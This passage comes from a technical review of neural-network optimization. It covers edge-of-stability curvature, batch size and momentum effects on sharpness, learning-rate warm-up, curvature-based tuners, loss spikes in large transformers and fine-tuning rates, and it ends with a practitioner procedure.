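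They also found that βσ_u², rescaled to match the gap at B = 50, tracked the gap at the other four batch sizes. These tests support the predicted scaling of the gap but not its absolute size, which is sensitive to how one measures α. The formula also gives the gap below 2/η, while they measured it below the full-batch plateau, which was about 8 higher than 2/η.

The approximation is poor for large gaps. In the convolutional network, λ_max was 71 lower with batches of 50 than with full batches. For noise that lowers λ_max by 71 in the equation before the approximation, the formula gives a drop of only 46. The derivation also assumes that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η, that the noise is moderate, and that α, β and the Hessian stay nearly constant.

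### Two explanations for the lower plateau

Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law of the kind Liao and colleagues report. They plotted the gap below 2/η against batch size for several networks and learning rates, and no fixed exponent fit the results. The disagreement is partly due to the reference level. Measured from 2/η, the fully connected network's gap is 9 at B = 50 and negative at B = 1,000, so it cannot follow a power law in B. Runs with different batch sizes also take different paths, so their curvature and noise may not differ by a simple factor.

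The two accounts also differ about the cause. In the equations of Liao and colleagues, gradient noise is enough to lower λ_max even if every mini-batch has the same Hessian. Andreyev and Beneventano tried adding two kinds of gradient noise, and neither lowered λ_max. But SGD's noise is usually strongest along steep directions, and both kinds lacked the correlations that concentrate it there. Their noise along u may have been much weaker than SGD's, so this comparison does not rule out the gradient-noise account.

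The loss spikes are stronger evidence that variation in the mini-batch Hessians matters. With gradient noise alone, raising η to a value still below 2/λ_max should widen the oscillation and gradually lower λ_max, without sudden instability. But the loss spiked even though λ_max was below 2/η after the increase. Both effects could occur in the same run, with gradient noise lowering λ_max and the varying Hessians determining the learning rate at which SGD becomes unstable.

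### Momentum widens the difference between batch sizes

Andreyev and colleagues repeated the experiments with momentum, again on image classification with squared-error loss. Batch sharpness still rose and levelled off, but the level now depended on batch size. With a momentum setting of β (not the β in the sharpness gap), it settled near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches. For large batches it settled near the classical full-batch thresholds for Polyak and Nesterov momentum. At η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, the predicted levels are:

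| Method | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 400 | 400 |
| Polyak momentum | 40 | 760 |
| Nesterov momentum | 40 | 271 |

Polyak momentum therefore lets training enter regions almost twice as sharp as plain SGD allows when batches are large, but only a tenth as sharp as plain SGD allows when they are small. In training on 8,000 images, the small-batch limit applied at batch sizes of 16 or less. The transition between the two limits spans a wide range of batch sizes, which includes much practical CIFAR-10 training. Nesterov momentum reached its large-batch limit at a batch size almost ten times smaller than Polyak momentum did.

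The small-batch level matches the linear theory, in which accumulated noise makes momentum SGD about as stable as plain SGD at a rate of η/(1 − β). Andreyev and colleagues tested this with batches of four and found that momentum SGD with β = 0.9 and η = 0.001 reached about the same λ_max as plain SGD with η = 0.01, although the parameters followed different paths.

Raising η or shrinking the batch made the loss spike, as did raising β when batches were small. This suggests that these runs were also near a stability limit. But no theorem yet shows that batch sharpness determines stability for SGD with momentum, and Andreyev and colleagues treat it as an indicator.

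*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises such results in the form

curvature ≤ 2/(ηΓ),

where Γ depends on the optimizer and the batch size. For the plateaus above, Γ is 1 for plain SGD. With Polyak momentum of 0.9, it is 10 for small batches and about 0.53 for large ones.

### Do moderate batches behave like full batches?

The linear analysis by Mulayoff and Michaeli implies that the stability threshold is close to 2/λ_max even at moderate batch sizes. Some measurements agree. In the fully connected network that Liao and colleagues trained, λ_max was only 5% below 2/η at B = 50 and almost exactly at its full-batch value at B = 1,000. In each setting, Andreyev and Beneventano found a critical batch size above which the plateau of λ_max flattens towards its full-batch value.

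The convolutional network is harder to reconcile with the theory. At B = 50 its λ_max was 131, about 35% below 2/η. The simpler linear limit is 2λ_max/(λ_max² + pV), where V is the variance of the single-example curvatures along the top eigenvector. This limit equals the learning rate of 0.01 only if the standard deviation of those curvatures is about five times their mean. For Gaussian features it is 1.4 times the mean.

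A few examples with extreme curvature could produce such a large spread. Variation in other directions could also lower the threshold, as in the trace condition. Or the true threshold could be higher than 0.01, with gradient noise holding λ_max below the level at which SGD becomes unstable. Measuring the single-example curvatures, or restarting the run at a slightly higher rate, would help distinguish these possibilities.

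The linear theory gives the largest stable learning rate for a particular set of single-example Hessians near a minimum, but it doesn't predict which Hessians a network will reach while its loss is still falling. Two networks with the same batch size and learning rate can therefore stop at very different values of λ_max without contradicting the theory.

### Does SGD prefer flat solutions?

Because smaller batches lower λ_max, researchers often describe SGD as seeking flat regions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies a deep linear network in which whether SGD seeks flat or sharp regions depends on the data. The network multiplies its input by successive weight matrices, and the targets are a linear function of the input plus random label noise. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the network's output unchanged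 but changes the curvature. The loss therefore has many equally good minima, some of them arbitrarily sharp.

To find which minimum SGD selects, Xu and colleagues use an established approximation in which SGD minimizes

L + (η/4)E‖g_B‖².

The full gradient is zero at every minimum of L, so the extra term does not favor one minimum over another in full-batch training. Mini-batch gradients still vary there because of the label noise, and SGD is biased toward the minima where they vary least, which are not always the flattest.

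A two-layer example shows the difference. The network has one input of variance 1 and two outputs. The first target equals the input and the second is zero, with label noise of variance s₁ and s₂ respectively. If the first layer's weight is a, the second layer's weights must be 1/a and 0. The trace of the Hessian is

2a² + 1/a²,

which is smallest, at 2.83, when a² = 0.71. The average squared length of a single-example gradient is

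(s₁ + s₂)a² + s₁/a².

If the two noise variances are equal, the gradient variance is a multiple of the trace, so SGD selects the flattest minimum. If s₁ = 0.01 and s₂ = 1, the gradient variance is lowest at a² = 0.10, where the trace is 10.2. SGD therefore selects a minimum 3.6 times as sharp as the flattest one. As s₁ approaches zero, the trace at the selected minimum grows without limit.

Xu and colleagues found the same trend in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, with both squared-error and cross-entropy losses. The trace of the Hessian was larger when the label noise was spread more unevenly across the outputs. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent during a run stopped the drift towards sharper solutions.

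This preference is separate from the stability limit. The exact solution assumes that η approaches zero, so 2/η grows without bound and stability does not limit the curvature. At an ordinary learning rate, SGD could drift towards sharper minima only until they became unstable. Sharpness in the model is also defined by the trace, which can be much larger than λ_max. A low λ_max in small-batch training can therefore reflect the stability limit or the effect of gradient noise on self-stabilisation, even if SGD has no general preference for flat solutions.

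The tests on recurrent networks and transformers, and the 2018 LSTM runs, extend the evidence about curvature beyond image classification. They did not include batch sharpness, which Andreyev and Beneventano measured only on image tasks, as did Andreyev and colleagues. It is not yet known whether batch sharpness also settles near 2/η when SGD trains a large language model.

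## Can a measured ceiling be used to set the learning rate?

At the edge of stability, a measured ceiling mostly reflects the learning rate already in use, so it can't by itself identify the best rate for a whole run. Researchers have still used curvature to plan warm-ups, adjust the rate automatically, prevent loss spikes and choose fine-tuning rates, with mixed results.

### Warm-up

Most modern schedules begin with a warm-up, usually a linear rise from near zero to the peak rate. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) trained fully connected networks, ResNets and transformers with SGD and Adam, and found that warm-up helps almost entirely by allowing a higher peak rate. At a fixed peak, a longer warm-up helped only slightly.

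How warm-up lowers the curvature depends on the initial weights. Many image networks start with large outputs and high sharpness. The sharpness falls naturally under small steps, and a slow warm-up gives it time to do so before the learning rate becomes high. Networks with small initial outputs, including standard transformers, start in flat regions where sharpness tends to rise. As the learning rate and sharpness increase, they soon reach the stability threshold, and repeated cycles of self-stabilization then push the sharpness down as the rate climbs. Kalra and Barkeshli expect these networks to gain less from warm-up because they start in a flat region.

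One of their fully connected networks had a peak rate of 32/λ_max, 16 times the classical limit of 2/λ_max, with λ_max measured at initialization. Training diverged without warm-up. With a 64-step warm-up, the loss jumped, the sharpness dropped abruptly, and training continued. The initial limit was therefore a poor guide to the peak rate.

Kalra and Barkeshli use a line search to estimate a limit on the learning rate, then start warm-up there instead of at zero. This shortens warm-up, and for some combinations of peak rate and initial sharpness it makes warm-up unnecessary.

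*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that sharpness is extremely low at initialization but jumps after the first update, so a limit measured before any update could be far too high. The loss landscape then becomes flatter as training proceeds. The paper therefore recommends a longer warm-up for a higher peak rate. However, the best warm-up was 1,024 steps at peaks of both 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁷, so doubling the peak did not require a longer warm-up in that comparison.

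Very short warm-ups also make tuning less reliable. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tested a method for transferring the best learning rate from narrow networks to wide ones. When warm-up took 1–5% of training, the loss curves were too noisy for the transfer to work. The curves were smoother at 10%, and the main experiments used 20%.

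Warm-up can help even if the curvature never changes. For a direction with fixed curvature h, *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* averages the logarithm of the one-step loss factor, (1 − ηh)², over a linear warm-up to a peak rate η. If ηh is below about 1.28, warm-up steps shrink the loss more slowly on average than steps at the peak rate. Between 1.28 and 2, they shrink it faster because some of them use rates close to the ideal, 1/h. Warm-up still shrinks the loss on average until ηh reaches about 4.59, although training at a constant rate above 2/h would diverge.

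That average does not show the error growth at the end of the warm-up. In a direction with curvature h = 20, a 100-step warm-up to η = 0.15 raises ηh to 3. Once the rate passes 0.1, the remaining steps multiply any error in that direction by about 500,000. Gradient noise always leaves some error there, so a real run could stay stable at this peak rate only if the curvature fell before the warm-up ended.

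### What the theory of warm-up proves

A global smoothness constant β cannot explain warm-up, because it gives the same maximum learning rate at every step. Two papers from 2025 replace it with a curvature bound that changes during training. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) uses generalized smoothness, a family of assumptions in which the bound can depend on the size of the gradient. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) point out that the gradient sometimes grows in the first steps, so a bound based on its size would imply a lower rate just when practitioners raise it.

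They tie the bound to the loss instead. The largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian may be at most

H₀ + H₁(L − L_min),

where L_min is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. They prove that this holds for some simple networks, such as two-layer networks with a penalty on large weights. The matching learning rate is

η = 1 / (10H₀ + 20H₁(L − L_min)),

which rises as the loss falls.

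A constant rate has to be low enough for the high curvature at the start, which makes it too low for the rest of the run. For convex losses, Alimisis and colleagues prove that the number of steps a constant rate needs to come within ε of the minimum grows as 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that includes H₁ and the starting loss. With the rising rate, H₁ adds only a number of steps that doesn't depend on ε, and the 1/ε term depends on H₀. The rising rate helps most when the starting point is poor. For general non-convex losses, it improves only the numerical constants in their bound.

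The theorems are also loose. One covers losses whose squared gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss. If the starting excess is Δ, the rising rate needs at most a number of steps that includes the term 40H₁Δ/μ, while a constant rate needs at least

H₁Δ · log(Δ/ε) / (4μ(log Δ + 1)).

For Δ = 10, the constant rate's lower bound exceeds the other rate's upper bound only if ε is below about 10⁻²²⁸, so this theorem doesn't establish an advantage at any precision a real run would need.

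Alimisis and colleagues trained language models with 70 to 410 million parameters using SGD at a very low learning rate. After a brief initial phase, the estimated curvature fell roughly in proportion to the loss. Their formula for the estimate compares gradients from two different mini-batches, so it includes sampling noise as well as curvature.

They then tested a simplified rule with Adam. The rule divides the scheduled rate by the larger of 1 and L/C, where L is the current loss and C is a tuned constant. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 10.8, so with C = 4 the rate starts at 37% of its peak and reaches the peak when the loss falls to 4. On three language models and a small vision transformer, this rule matched a tuned linear warm-up, and both beat training without warm-up. The rule needs as much tuning as a linear warm-up, since C has to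 be tuned instead of the warm-up length.

### Tuners that follow the curvature

A more ambitious approach is to recompute the learning rate from curvature at every step. Roulet and colleagues tested two classical ways of doing this with full batches, the greedy rule and a line search that lowers the rate until the loss falls enough. Both generally did worse than a tuned constant rate on image networks and a small language model, although the line search sometimes did better early in training.

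Noise is the usual cause of short-horizon bias, but it can't explain this because the gradients were exact. Roulet and colleagues attribute the problem to the same feedback that arises when η = 1/λ_max is recomputed during training. The tuners held the rate just below the stability threshold, so the sharpness kept rising and the rate kept falling. In one comparison, the chosen rate fell by three orders of magnitude.

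The earlier two-parameter loss, ½sx² + 2(30 − s), reproduces this feedback. At a constant η = 0.1, the oscillation keeps bringing the curvature s back to around 20. If a tuner sets η = 1.9/s at every step, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the oscillation dies out. Without the oscillation to limit it, s grows from 20 to about 89 over 1,000 steps, while η falls from 0.095 to 0.021.

Roulet and colleagues designed a tuner that avoids the feedback, called Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning (CDAT). For an optimizer that moves by −ηu, it sets

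η = σ · gᵀu / uᵀHu.

This is the greedy rule when σ = 1 and the one-step ceiling when σ = 2, where the quadratic model predicts no progress. Yet σ = 2 always beat σ = 1 in full-batch training, and it matched or beat a tuned constant rate in most cases. A value of 2.0625 usually did slightly better than 2, while 2.5 generally led to divergence. The rate rose early in training, much like a warm-up, and the sharpness stayed flat or fell slightly.

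Roulet and colleagues also tried η = σ/λ_max, which does not depend on the update direction. With that rule, σ = 2 performed poorly, but σ = 3 could beat a constant rate.

Tuned schedules with warm-up and decay could outperform CDAT even in full-batch training. With mini-batches, CDAT's advantage shrank, and the best σ grew in proportion to the batch size up to a point. At some batch sizes, the greedy σ = 1 was better than σ = 2. With Adam, CDAT was generally no better than the tuned baselines.

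These mini-batch results help explain why some greedy tuners look successful. *ADLER* (Balboni and Bacciu, 2024) computes the greedy rate on each mini-batch, using only the part of the Hessian that comes from the loss function's dependence on the network's outputs. That part never has negative eigenvalues, so the formula can't return a negative rate. The method smooths the logarithm of the rate over many steps and takes about twice as much computation as one SGD run.

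ADLER and the best of ten constant SGD rates reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ADLER was more accurate in five of six settings. Its largest gain was from 30.4% to 39.9%, for a ResNet with ReLU units, and its one loss was from 36.0% to 31.2%. In some settings the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

The baseline was weak. It used ten constant rates from 0.00001 to 0.3, each about 3.1 times the previous one, so the best constant rate could easily lie between two of them. Training also used no momentum, weight decay or learning-rate decay. ADLER's test loss rose sharply after about ten passes through the data. The experiment shows that a curvature rule can replace a coarse search for a constant rate, but it doesn't compare the rule with a well-tuned schedule.

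### Loss spikes in large transformers

In billion-parameter models, measuring curvature has been more useful for finding the cause of instability than for setting the learning rate. Ramasinghe and colleagues used their estimator to track λ_max and the preconditioned sharpness while training transformers with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the largest with 3 billion parameters, at a peak rate of 0.008. The 8-layer model trained smoothly. In the two deeper models, both measures surged during learning-rate warm-up, and the loss spiked and diverged.

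Ramasinghe and colleagues saw Adam's rescaling respond to spikes in λ_max, but not always enough to keep the curvature below the threshold. One reason they give is that Adam's running average lags behind a sudden spike.

Since curvature grew with depth, they proposed adding depth gradually. The model trains with half its layers while the learning rate warms up. The other layers start frozen with zero weights, so they pass their input through unchanged. After the warm-up, the frozen layers unlock in four groups, 500 steps apart. Their weights grow from zero, so the curvature rises gradually.

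The main test used 1-billion-parameter models and the same peak rate of 0.008, a deliberately difficult setting. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. QK-Norm and Softcap are existing methods that limit the scores inside the attention layers.

| Training text | No stabilizer | QK-Norm | Softcap | Depth warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | diverged | 49.88 | 51.41 | 25.02 |
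| DCLM | 165.62 | 61.57 | 43.38 | 22.64 |
| OLMo-Mix | diverged | diverged | diverged | 18.54 |

A rate of 0.008 is 20 times the usual 0.0004 for this kind of model. At 0.0004, a model with depth warm-up and no learning-rate warm-up converged about as well as one with a standard tuned schedule, and trained more steadily. Depth warm-up therefore widens the range of usable rates, but this comparison doesn't show that it produces a better model at the usual rate. In a longer run of 25 billion tokens, depth warm-up reached a perplexity of 18.35, compared with 20.28 for QK-Norm, a difference of 0.10 in loss.

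As tested, the method does not use curvature measurements to make decisions during a run. The schedule for adding layers is fixed in advance, and unlocking all the remaining layers at once gave similar results. There is evidence that curvature surges and loss spikes coincide, but it does not establish which comes first. Curvature is useful as a warning only if it rises before the loss does.

### Choosing a rate for fine-tuning

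When training continues on new data, a ceiling can measure the risk to what the model already does well. Kalra and colleagues had measured a learning rate for OLMo-2 above which an update from new data raises the loss on web text. To test whether this limit matters in practice, they trained the model on 1 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with web text, varying the learning rate and the share of web text.

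Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest with little web text and a learning rate above the limit. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, was best preserved at rates below the limit. The best compromise was about 60% web text at a rate of 0.00003. Measurements on the checkpoint before fine-tuning had predicted about 70%, where the limits for the different tasks were closest together. This prediction is useful and took only a few forward passes per measurement, but it comes from one model and one pair of data sources.

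The learning rate also affects forgetting when the fine-tuning loss is the same. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models to follow instructions. At equal training loss, the runs with higher rates scored worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's.

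Their explanation is that doubling the step roughly doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the decrease in loss, because the loss curves upwards along a single update. Large steps therefore change the representations more for the same total improvement. A sharper starting point has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

This makes the end of pre-training important, since lowering the rate lets sharpness rise. As a substitute for λ_max, Rofin and colleagues measured how much small random changes to the weights altered several models' predictions. In two models whose learning rate was held constant and then decayed, this measure was flat until the decay began and then rose steeply. For one, SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the link between decay and sharpness is partly correlational, and they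 did not study how well the fine-tuned models did on new instructions.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested never lowering the learning rate during pre-training. They searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each pre-trained model. The table compares models trained without decay with whichever decaying schedule did best on each measure.

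| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The models trained without decay were worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards in every row, though the gain of 0.3 points is small. Decay also left the 1-billion-parameter model with a Hessian trace two to three times as large. Across the seven schedules for that model, a larger trace went with a lower score after fine-tuning, but the correlation of −0.71 falls short of the magnitude of about 0.75 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven points. The experiment is good evidence that the schedule affects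 fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that curvature is the reason.

### A procedure for practitioners

The line search along the optimizer's update takes the least computation of these measurements. It needs five or six forward passes, so running it every 100 steps adds roughly 2% to the training computation. *Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (Venkatasubramanian et al., 2026) gets a similar limit from one Hessian-vector product. The steps below work with either method.

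1. **Start of warm-up.** Take a few small updates, then measure the one-step limit on batches that did not produce the update. Start the warm-up at or below that rate. Don't use the limit as the peak rate.
2. **Peak rate.** Compare several rates on runs that are as long as possible and include the final decay. To check how much room is left, use Beneventano's test of restarting from a checkpoint with a slightly higher rate.
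3. **During training.** Log the one-step limit and, where the software allows, the preconditioned sharpness. Compare each value with its own recent history, since both tend to follow the rate. If the limit drops suddenly while the rate is unchanged, save a checkpoint and consider a lower rate or a slower warm-up.
4. **Before enlarging the batch.** Estimate the noise scale. Raise the rate in proportion to the batch only while noise dominates, and check the new setting with a short restart, because the estimate can be off by a factor of ten or more.
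5. **Before fine-tuning.** Measure the limit for the loss on data that represents the abilities to keep, using updates from the new data. Stay below it if those abilities matter, and try higher rates if only the new task does. Then test both kinds of ability directly, because the limit describes one step and fine-tuning takes many.
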